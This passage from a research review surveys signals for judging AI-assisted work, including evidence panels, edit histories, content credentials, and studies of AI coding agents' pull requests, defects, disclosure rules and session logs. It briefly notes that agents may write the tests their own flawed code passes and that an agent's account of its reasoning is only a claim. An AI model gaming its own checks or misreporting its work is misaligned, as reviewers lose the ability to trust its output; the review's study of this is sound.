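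*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions, includes a more detailed statement. The author names the two Claude models that helped with the code, analysis and writing, and takes responsibility for the result. The author also reports that a mechanical check matched every row in a list of the paper's numerical claims to the stored results, but that independent human sign-off is still pending, and warns readers not to assume that a person has independently approved every statement. A reader can therefore spend less time looking for copying errors and more on whether the results support the conclusions.

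### Showing the evidence for each claim

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested a display called Provenance Density. A panel beside an AI-generated text shows how many of its claims a search has verified, such as "5/5", and names the sources. The score behind the panel works as follows:

1. An AI model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. A program searches the web for each claim and takes the top three results.
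3. Each result gets a weight, w = reputation × match³. Reputation is 1 for sites such as government pages, Wikipedia and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for the rest. Match is the share of the claim's capitalised words, mostly names, that appear in the search result.
4. The model answers the original question five times, and another program finds the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other, P.

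The score is

D = (1 − P) × tanh( (1/5) × Σ over claims (Σ over sources w)^1.2 )

Here Σ means "add up", and tanh turns any positive number into a number between 0 and 1, so that each extra piece of evidence adds less than the last. The exponent 1.2 gives several sources for one claim slightly more credit than the same number of sources spread over several claims.

If a text has five claims, each supported by one government page that contains all the names in the claim, every weight is 1, the sum is 5, and the score is tanh(1), or about 0.76. If one of the model's five answers contradicts the other four, 4 of the 10 possible pairs conflict, P is 0.4, and the score falls to 0.46.

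The formula has two weaknesses for a document like the market report. First, it ignores unsupported claims, so a report with 20 well-supported claims and an invented market size scores above 0.99, the same as it would without the invented figure. Second, it matches on names, so a web page about the right company in the right country counts as full support even if it gives a different number. The panel's count of verified claims would help with the first problem, because a reader who saw "20/21" would know that one claim wasn't verified.

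#### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues left the live score out of their experiment with readers. They wrote six short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, while others contained fluently written fabrications, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in the history of silk. Each of the 81 participants read one text with no signal, one with a banner saying that AI had generated it, and one with the evidence panel. They rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

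| | False texts | True texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI label | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

With no signal, participants rated the false texts slightly higher than the true ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The panel raised ratings of true texts and lowered ratings of false ones. In Altay and Gilardi's study, by contrast, the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines about equally.

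Part of the pattern may come from the topics. In the condition without a signal, the only true text was about quantum computing, and the false ones were about silk and matcha. In the label condition, the quantum text was false and the other two were true. If people found the quantum text harder to believe whether or not it was true, this would shrink the gap without a signal and widen the gap with a label. For example, if the quantum topic lowered a text's score by one point, the corrected gaps would be +0.50 with no signal and +0.66 with the label, so the label would have had almost no effect. The panel's corrected gap would be +4.65, so the topics can't explain its advantage over the label.

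But only one of the three groups (about 27 people if the groups were equal) saw the panel next to a false text, and that text was always the one about matcha. Zhang and colleagues call for a replication that tests every topic in both versions.

The panel was also always right, showing every claim as verified for true texts and none for false ones. Participants could therefore have done well by copying its verdict without thinking about the evidence. The researchers chose this design to test the display separately from the search behind it, and they treat the result as an upper limit. Altay and Gilardi's "false" tag was always right too.

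#### Evidence without a verdict

Readers would learn more about a report if they could use evidence that nobody had already judged for them. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, with a chatbot that analyses records of website visits and shows how it got each figure. If it reports that 31.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their shopping carts, the reader can point at the number and see that 67.3% put something in a cart and 36% reached the checkout, a difference of 31.3 percentage points.

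In one of their experiments, 90 people who worked with data rated the accuracy of ten statements from −3 to 3. Four of the statements were wrong. A third of the participants saw only the statements, a third also saw the program code and its output, and a third saw the steps, with every error marked in red.

| | Correct statements | Wrong statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
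| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The steps produced the largest gap, but the red marks may account for much of it. The code had no marks, so people who saw it had to find the errors themselves. They still did much better than people who saw only the statements, even though 16 of the 30 had little or no coding experience. Of the results here, this one best supports the idea that readers can use raw evidence without a verdict. It didn't work for everyone, as one participant decided the statements were accurate because they mostly matched the code's output.

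Two of the errors were real figures used in the wrong place, much like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in the papers by AI agents. One statement was that 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came from email, but the figure covered all ages. A link to the data would not expose such an error unless the reader noticed that a step was missing.

Participants who saw the chatbot's errors marked in red rated it less reliable overall (0.77) than those who saw only the code (1.80), although both groups read the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found something similar when an AI assistant visibly corrected an adviser. A sender who shows their working may therefore help the recipient but seem less reliable as a result.

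Law and colleagues measured perceived accuracy, but they caution that people may not act on their perceptions. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring behaviour, because participants submitted final answers after seeing an AI model's answer. Links to sources tended to make people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected the model's answer when it conflicted with the sources.

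Some participants also found an answer more credible simply because it had sources, and one treated missing sources as a red flag. A sender could therefore gain credibility from references that an AI model invented, as long as nobody opens the links.

#### How often a real display would be wrong

Zhang and colleagues ran the live score on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, an AI model from 2024. Another model judged 41 of the answers false. The score had an AUC of 0.535. AUC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The web evidence alone did slightly worse than chance (0.470), and the check for contradictions did somewhat better (0.601).

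Part of the problem seems to be that the web has plenty of support for popular mistakes. Of the 200 questions, 150 came from a test built around common misconceptions, and the other 50 were about recent events. Answers to the misconception questions had a higher average support score (0.79 versus 0.64), but a quarter of them were false, compared with only three of the 50 answers about recent events. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the judging model had the official answers only for the misconception questions and may have missed errors in the others.

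The effect of any badge on discernment depends on how strongly recipients react to it and how well it separates sound work from flawed work:

discernment = (acceptance with badge − acceptance without) × (share of sound reports with badge − share of flawed reports with badge)

Suppose recipients accept 90% of reports that have an evidence badge and 20% of those that don't. If every sound report has the badge and no flawed report does, discernment is 0.70. If the badge's AUC is 0.535, sound reports have it just 7 percentage points more often than flawed ones, and discernment falls to 0.70 × 0.07, or about 0.05.

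Such a badge could also increase misuse. If these recipients accepted half of flawed reports before the badge, they would accept more afterwards if over 43% of flawed reports earned it. Zhang and colleagues worry that users will stop reading the text and start "scanning for the green bar". They also list ways to inflate the score, such as imitating a trusted web address or filling the web with pages that repeat a claim.

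A badge based on the sender's own files could be more accurate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces numbers to an agent's results. It certified 85 numbers, and human checkers agreed that 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers tested, and most of the rest were traceable too. A recipient could rely fairly safely on its certifications and check the other numbers by hand.

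### Records of how the sender worked

Prompt and edit histories let the recipient see some of what the sender saw. In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) built a text editor that stores a writer's conversation with an AI model. It highlights text the AI wrote or influenced, counts the prompts, and shows on a timeline which prompt led to which passage. Thirteen creative writers tried it with a short story and felt more in control of the text. They also thought it would be a good way to show publishers how they had used AI, but no readers took part.

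*Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing platform that logs typing, pasting and AI help, then issues a digitally signed certificate so that readers can detect later changes. Thirty people who looked at screenshots of certificates rated them 4.34 out of 5 for usability and 4.36 for fairness and trust. They didn't have to judge whether a document was accurate, so the ratings don't show that certificates would help them do so.

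The platform doesn't record what happens outside its editor, so a writer can ask an AI model for text on a phone and type it in by hand. An AI agent can also operate the editor for them, although the platform's detector caught 17 of 20 such sessions and flagged none of the 17 human ones. Some writers felt uneasy about being recorded in such detail, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the records could turn into routine surveillance.

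Even people with no reason to cheat can produce inaccurate records. In the *Unspectacular Feed* study, 15 content creators uploaded AI-made or AI-edited images and described how AI had been used. For one image, they had no original source and no chat log. Nine creators attached an image as the source anyway, and three attached links to chat logs from other tasks. To a recipient who didn't open the links, these disclosures would have looked more complete than ones with those fields correctly left blank.

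A record of the sender's prompts could help the recipient of the market report if they look for specific things, such as whether the sender asked where the market size came from. In an earlier study, analysts checking AI-produced analyses began by asking what the tool had done, which a log would show. But reading forty prompts takes time that may be better spent comparing one figure with its source. A record of how much text the AI wrote is even less useful, because it doesn't show whether anyone checked the figures. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* suggests using edit histories and maps of who wrote what to show human effort. These might restore trust in the sender without improving the recipient's decisions.

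### Content credentials

Content credentials are signed records inside a file that say which device or software made it and how people have edited it since. Adobe, Google, Microsoft and other companies back the main standard, C2PA. A credential on the market report could show that a particular program had produced the file and that nobody had altered it afterwards, but the market size could still be wrong. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid credential doesn't prove that the content is true, and that trust in the content depends on trust in whoever signed it. The recipient therefore still has to judge whether to trust the sender.

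People can mistake a problem with a post's credentials for a sign that the post is false. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock social media feed and had them rate the posts before and after the researchers added provenance credentials. The credentials often lowered trust in deceptive images and videos, particularly when they revealed that someone had combined several pictures. But trust also fell when a credential was incomplete or invalid, and in some cases people came to disbelieve honest posts. Credentials can be incomplete or invalid for innocent reasons, for example because someone used software that doesn't support the standard.

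*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also describes the opposite mistake of treating a credible history as proof of truth. A recipient who sees a valid signature on the report might check the figures less carefully, although the signature doesn't show that they're correct.

Credentials can also be wrong about a file's origin, which is all they certify. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues analysed the C2PA standard in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) and found that attackers can replace a file's timestamp without detection. They also describe someone using a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but an Adobe tool continued to report the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation.

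Credentials are less developed for written work than for pictures. Young and colleagues note that credentials work only in file formats that can hold them, such as Office documents and PDFs. If the sender pastes two paragraphs of the report into an email, the email won't include the credential.

### A person who answers for the work

The second most common wish in the Microsoft survey was for senders who can explain the work and answer for it. One respondent objected to colleagues who, when asked about part of their work, say that the AI generated it. A named person gives the recipient someone to ask, and the answers can show how well that person knows the work. A sender who checked the market size can say which study it came from and what it covers, while one who didn't will struggle. In the study by Ma and colleagues, a few questions showed that two designers didn't understand the analyses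 they had handed in.

A name alone is weaker evidence that someone checked the work. The policies that Hoque and colleagues reviewed, from publishers, academic bodies and the US Copyright Office, agree that authors are responsible for text an AI model generates. If every author accepts responsibility because the rules require it, readers can't tell from that acceptance who checked. Managers who approve dozens of documents a week may sign without reading, and a recipient who feels the manager shares the responsibility may not check either.

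*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) distinguishes these cases by rating human authority over a piece of work from 0 to 4. A nominal approver with unclear authority scores 1. An arrangement with clear responsibilities, criteria for accepting the work and a workable way to correct or withdraw it scores 3. A score of 4 requires that someone has used the arrangement, for example by rejecting or revising the work. The recipient could ask the sender a simpler question, such as what they changed in the AI's draft.

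### The sender's track record

A sender can't easily fake years of good work, but how much the recipient learns from that record depends on whether they find out which reports were right. Suppose again that 4% of reports from a sender who always checks contain a serious error, compared with 20% from one who never does, and that the recipient initially considers the two kinds of sender equally likely. Each report that turns out to be sound multiplies the odds that the sender checks by 0.96 / 0.80, or 1.2. After ten sound reports, the chance that this sender checks is 86%, and the risk of a serious error in the next report has fallen from 12% to about 6%.

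One serious error divides the odds by five, which cancels out almost nine sound reports. After ten sound reports and one flawed one, the chance falls to 55%. The Microsoft respondent who wrote "I'll be on guard for any future work from that person" after receiving careless work reacted in roughly the right way.

A report that looks sound but that nobody has tested shouldn't change the recipient's estimate of how reliable the sender's work is. Checking a few figures in every report therefore gives the recipient a track record sooner than waiting to see the consequences of using the reports. That record becomes less useful when the sender changes how they work.

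Platforms can publish a sender's record for people who don't know them, but the record may measure disclosure rather than accuracy. Profiles in *Unspectacular Feed* show how much of a person's AI use they have disclosed. Of the 15 viewers in the study, 11 agreed that the profile helped them judge a creator's reputation, and 14 said it influenced their trust in posts. But someone who always discloses AI use can still pass on wrong figures. The viewers partly separated disclosure from trustworthiness. In 26 of 135 ratings, they were comfortable with how a post disclosed AI use but had little trust in what the image showed.

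### Comparing the signals

The signals differ in what they reveal and in how a careless sender could get one without doing the work.

| Signal | What the recipient learns | How a careless sender could get around it | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" label | That AI was involved | Leave it off | Mostly ratings of texts and senders |
| Sources or steps for each claim | Where a figure came from | Add links that don't support the claim | Ratings of true and false claims (Zhang and colleagues, Law and colleagues); submitted answers (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) |
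| Statement of what was checked | Which parts need another look | Claim checks they didn't make | No test of whether recipients decide better |
| Prompt or edit history | How the sender used AI | Use AI in another program | Opinions of writers and of people who saw certificates |
| Content credentials | Which tool made the file, and any later edits | Sign a file with wrong figures in it | Ratings of images and videos (Feng and colleagues) |
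| Named person | Whom to ask | Sign without reading | No test of whether recipients decide better |
| Track record | How often earlier work was right | Change how they work | Opinions about a record of disclosure |

Only the study of links to sources recorded whether people accepted correct and incorrect answers, and those answers came from an AI model they were using themselves. No published experiment seems to have tested whether any of these signals changes what a recipient does with a colleague's sound or flawed document. The closest evidence on whether people take a sender's word comes from the rely-or-verify game, in which most managers paid to check what AI users told them.

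A specific statement may persuade more people than "I checked the numbers", because the recipient can test it. Suppose the sender writes that they compared all the competitors' prices with public price lists, but they never did, and one price in five is wrong as a result. A recipient who looks up one price has a 20% chance of catching the lie, and one who looks up three has about a 49% chance. This test can't catch a sender who lied about checking prices that happen to be right, but that lie doesn't harm the decision.

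Choudhuri and colleagues propose combining several signals in a short summary sent with the document, stating who is accountable, what AI contributed, what was checked and by whom, which questions remain open and what the recipient should do. They suggest that an AI model could draft the summary from the history of the work, and that the sender would then confirm and complete it. This makes sense for the part about AI's contribution, because people forget what the AI did. It is riskier for the part about checks. If the AI writes "figures compared with sources" and the sender only has to click "confirm", careless senders will produce the statement as easily as careful ones, as happened with polished writing. For the statement to be a useful signal, the sender would have to write down something they could know only from checking, such as the table and year in which they found the market size.

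## What happens in software projects, where AI involvement is often recorded?

Programmers decide every day whether to rely on each other's work, and they often leave a public record of the decision. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, someone who wants to change a project submits a *pull request*, which shows the lines they would add or remove and explains why. Someone in charge of the project then either merges the change into the software or closes the request without merging it. The submitter is like the sender of the market report, and the person who decides is like its recipient.

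Merging a change is better evidence of reliance than a rating, because people will run the code. Reviewers also have evidence that the recipient of the market report lacks, since many projects run automatic tests on each change. But Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues point out in *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) that code can pass its tests and still be wrong, and that the AI may have written some of those tests itself.

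AI involvement in software projects often leaves traces. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), GitHub Copilot's coding agent and Devin submit changes through their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) searched GitHub for the agents' own accounts and for other signs, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. Their dataset, AIDev, contained 456,535 pull requests by June 2025, and a later version, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), has 932,791.

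A developer who copies code from a chatbot into their own change leaves none of these traces. The "human" changes that researchers compare with agents' changes therefore include some AI-written code, which makes any real difference between the two groups harder to detect.

### Acceptance rates

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 pull requests from AI agents in popular projects with 6,628 that people had submitted to the same projects. The table gives their figures and adds a column for the share accepted among requests that were either accepted or rejected.

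| Submitted by | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted, of those decided | Median time to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 83% | 3.9 hours |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 75% | 0.3 hours |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 62% | 6.9 hours |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 71% | 2.4 hours |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 50% | 2.2 hours |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 54% | 17.2 hours |

Projects accepted pull requests from every agent less often than those from people, but part of the gap comes from requests that were apparently still open when the researchers collected the data. The agents also did different kinds of work than people. Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests and 8% of people's, and projects accepted 89% of Codex's documentation changes, compared with 77% of people's.

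The gap in acceptance rates shrinks when the AI-assisted and human pull requests are more closely matched. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of human ones, after similar review times. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), the human requests came from the same authors and projects. The difference was about 7 percentage points, compared with 24 for Claude Code in the table, although the samples also differed in other ways.

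Acceptance rates alone can't show whether reviewers trust agents the right amount. If 80% of people's changes and 50% of an agent's are sound, accepting changes at those rates could be perfectly calibrated. If 80% of both are sound, the same acceptance rates would mean that reviewers are rejecting good work from the agent.

Some pull requests are rejected for reasons other than poor code or distrust of AI, such as being duplicates. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite a study that found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7% of rejected requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises another study, in which most rejections were due to reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests.

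### When the submitter is known to the project

A submitter who has written much of a project's existing code has a track record there. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) compared AI-assisted pull requests in AIDev with 174,567 that people had submitted to the same projects over the same period. They ranked contributors by how much of the existing code each had written. The table compares the top half with people who had written none of it.

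| | Human-only changes | AI-assisted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged, submitter in the top half | 89.7% | 73.2% |
| Merged, submitter with no existing code | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| Merged changes with no comment or review from another person, top half | 15% | 61% |
| Merged changes with no comment or review from another person, no existing code | 23% | 87% |

For changes made without AI, the results mostly fit the idea that reviewers relied on track records. Known contributors got more of their work accepted than newcomers did. Newcomers' merged changes received slightly more comments and reviews on average, although a larger share of them received none. For changes made with AI, newcomers got more of their work accepted than known contributors did. Projects accepted those newcomers' changes after an average of about four hours, compared with nearly four days for newcomers without AI.

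Maintainers are unlikely to trust strangers more because they used AI. Gao and colleagues suspect that the AI-assisted changes were mostly easy ones. They also measured who had written each project's code as of just before its first AI-assisted request, so anyone who joined later counts as having written none, even if they have since written a lot. Some of these people may have had permission to merge their own changes, and a developer who does that is relying on their own AI output rather than somebody else's.

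Changes that agents submitted through their own accounts were merged less often (55%), though people commented on or reviewed nearly all of them. Some of these people were probably giving the agent instructions, since a comment from the developer who launched the agent counts here as a comment from someone else.

Whether AI changes get less scrutiny also depends on what counts as review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests, and for most of the rest only other AI agents had reviewed the code. A person had reviewed about 16%. Yet Li and colleagues found that 75% of people's pull requests had no formal review, compared with 58% of agents'. Gao and colleagues also counted ordinary comments, which probably explains part of why their results differ. A maintainer can also read a change carefully and merge it without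 writing anything, which leaves the same record as merging it unread.

### Defects after merging

The problems that accepted changes later cause give some idea of whether reviewers were too strict with AI work. If reviewers held AI changes to a higher standard than equally good human ones, the AI changes they accepted should cause fewer problems than the human changes they accepted.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found the opposite. Of 2,012 merged agent changes, 3.7% were followed within 30 days by a pull request that fixed them, compared with 2.3% of 4,063 human changes. People and an AI model checked whether each later pull request really corrected the earlier change. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Reviewers in these projects may therefore have been too lenient with agents, and don't seem to have been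 too strict.

The evidence is only suggestive, because agents may produce more changes that look right but are wrong, and even a strict reviewer would miss these. Agents may also make fixes easier. The same agent submitted 70% of the fixes to agent changes, and a developer who can start an agent in a minute may correct small flaws they would otherwise leave.

Another problem with counting fixes is that people who use AI seem to submit more of everything. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared changes by the same author in the same month at one company. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. The study found no significant sign of extra fixing beyond this general increase, but it may have missed a real difference because it couldn't tell whether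 a fix concerned the same files as the original change.

Agents also differ from each other. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that, within 90 days of merging, projects undid Codex's changes about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The other three agents didn't differ detectably from people. In Li and colleagues' data, projects accepted Codex's work most often among the agents and rejected Devin's most often. Reviewers may therefore have had some idea of which agents did better work, although Codex may also have had easier tasks. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that apparent differences in code quality between agents largely disappeared after allowing for the size of the change.

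Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code to see how soon somebody modified them, and ran the analysis 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent, they found that developers modified code from the AI agent Devin sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 analyses that compared projects with one another. But one edit often changes many lines in the same project. When they allowed for this, they found the difference in only 3 of the 22, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Code from the other agents, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

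Most of these results come from changes that agents submitted in late 2024 and the first half of 2025. Newer agents may do better, so these rates aren't a sound basis for deciding how much to check agents' work today.

### The same code with and without an AI tag

Experiments can separate distrust from code quality by showing reviewers identical code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review four pieces of code. The researchers randomly assigned each piece an author title, either the most junior or a very senior one, and a sentence beside the code saying either that AI had helped write it or that no AI had been involved.

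The AI disclosure had no detectable effect. Engineers rated authors who had used AI as 0.03 standard deviations less competent, with a confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. They left about as many comments on the code either way and were equally willing to recommend the author for a job.

By contrast, *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* reports an experiment in which engineers rated an author 9% less competent for using AI. Butler and colleagues describe what appears to be the same research, at a large Chinese technology company, and report that the whole penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, 98% of participants used AI to write code. But Schilke and Reimann found that even frequent AI users had less trust in other people who used it, so familiarity with AI may matter less than whether everyone in the workplace uses it.

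Some engineers may not have noticed the disclosure. The researchers didn't ask, but participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the disclosure and 7 of 236 on code without it, so at least some noticed it.

The author's title did affect the ratings. Engineers considered senior authors 0.18 standard deviations more competent and rated their code better, although the code was the same. The researchers had assigned the titles at random, so the titles were no evidence of the code's quality here, even if senior developers may well write better code on average. The reviewers seem to have judged the work partly by its source, much as Hovland and Weiss's students did.

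Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as written by a fictional AI tool and added the prompt it had supposedly received. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, spending about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more, on one 25-line section.

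But the extra time doesn't seem to have made the reviews more thorough. People who read closely move their eyes in shorter jumps, and participants' jumps were about as long with the mark as without it. Many participants still said they had reviewed the marked code more carefully. Recipients of a labelled market report might likewise feel they had checked it when they had only read it more slowly.

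Both teams used code with planted faults, but Butler and colleagues counted reviewers' comments, not the faults they caught, and Khojah and colleagues chose not to measure detection. The experiments therefore can't show whether a tag improves discernment. They suggest that among professionals who are used to AI, a tag alone explains little of the lower acceptance rates on GitHub. The volunteers who maintain open-source projects may react differently, because they have to deal with whatever strangers send them.

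### What projects ask submitters to disclose

Projects differ on whether submitters must disclose AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies in popular open-source projects. About 49% require disclosure, 47% don't mention it, and 5% state that it isn't required. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), 51% of policies required disclosure and 74% required human involvement, but some used vague thresholds, such as asking submitters to disclose AI use if it wrote a "significant" portion of the code.

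#### The Linux kernel

Besides asking for a label, the developers of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) require a person to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Under their policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, that person also adds a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to contribute the code. An AI agent may not add this line. The policy followed a discussion at a 2025 meeting of maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and came out with version 7.0 of the kernel, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

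The same document tells AI assistants that look for bugs to try to build a test that reproduces the bug, and to check that the fix works. If they couldn't build or test the fix, they must say so, because maintainers waste time on "unverified reports and untested fixes". This disclosure is close to the statement of what the sender checked, but it also usefully covers what nobody checked.

The label has been more controversial. In July 2026, the policy asked submitters to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and the model version. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that the model's name was free advertising and that the short form would still give reviewers a "careful review" signal (*[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*). Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked other developers for their views and mentioned that at least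 one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting changes. One developer suggested listing what the AI had done, such as design, code or tests.

Another proposal would have dropped the tag on the grounds that the information was flawed and had no clear purpose. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains several parts of the kernel, objected on the kernel's mailing list that the tag was already useful for many of the changes he received. So even people who see many such changes disagreed about whether the label helps.

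#### curl

Asking people to disclose AI use can fail when they have a reason to lie, as happened at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws, and AI made it easy to write reports that sounded plausible. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, added a form that required people to say whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had. He also tried banning reporters, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them publicly helped only a little.

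Curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. According to its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, rewards gave people too strong an incentive to invent problems, though the project still values valid reports. It now threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time. Because there is no reward, submitters no longer have to disclose AI use to qualify for one, but their reports must be valid.

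Rejecting every AI-assisted report would have been a mistake, because Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good ones that led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. curl no longer pays for reports, which reduces the incentive to send bad ones without curl having to work out who used AI. An office could similarly give people no credit for the number of reports they send.

### Session logs attached to code

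A submission can also include a record of how an AI agent worked. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), every change that Copilot's cloud agent has made since March 2026 carries a permanent link to the agent's log, which shows its reasoning, the tools it used and the tests it ran. The software attaches the link automatically, so the submitter doesn't have to remember or choose to disclose anything.

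Estes and colleagues compared what reviewers want to know with what such a log contains. The log shows directly which agent, model and prompt produced the change. For most other questions, such as whether the agent considered alternatives or tested the parts of the program that its change affects, reviewers have only clues to interpret. An agent's explanation of its own reasoning is a claim rather than an observation, so Estes and colleagues want summaries of logs to distinguish the two.

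AI reviewers find somewhat more problems in a coding agent's changes when they have the log of its work. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, gave AI reviewers 339 changes that coding agents had made. On average, the reviewers found 23.0% of the known problems with only the code and 25.9% when they also had the full log, which helped in only four of six setups. They found 29.0% with a simpler version of the log built around the agent's messages, and 30.4% with a map linking the agent's claims to the evidence for them.

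A log can help a reviewer decide what to check. In one example, an agent adding a feature to a data conversion program wrote in its log that the feature would still follow any custom rules developers had set. The AI reviewer tested this by setting a rule that should always produce 999, and got 1. Similarly, a log might reveal that the AI model assumed a regional market figure also applied to the new country, and the recipient would know what to look up.

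The researchers had an AI model write the list of known problems by comparing each change with a reference solution. They tested the method on 100 older pull requests, and it recovered 81% of the concerns human reviewers raised. But they measured how many problems reviewers found, and a reviewer that raises more concerns may also reject more good code. Estes and colleagues cite a study in which giving reviewers the full log wasn't the best way to catch incorrect changes without rejecting correct ones.

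There is little evidence on whether people use logs. Luo and colleagues found few human review comments of any kind in public projects that record agent sessions. The closest evidence comes from the eye-tracking experiment, in which 14 of the 32 participants said they had used the prompt shown with the marked code. Some checked the code against the prompt, while others used it to understand what the code was for. But a prompt takes seconds to read, and a full log can be far longer than the code change.

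Estes and colleagues plan to give human reviewers the code alone, the raw log, or a short summary that cites the log. They will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, and will also record review time and whether reviewers' confidence matches how often they are right.
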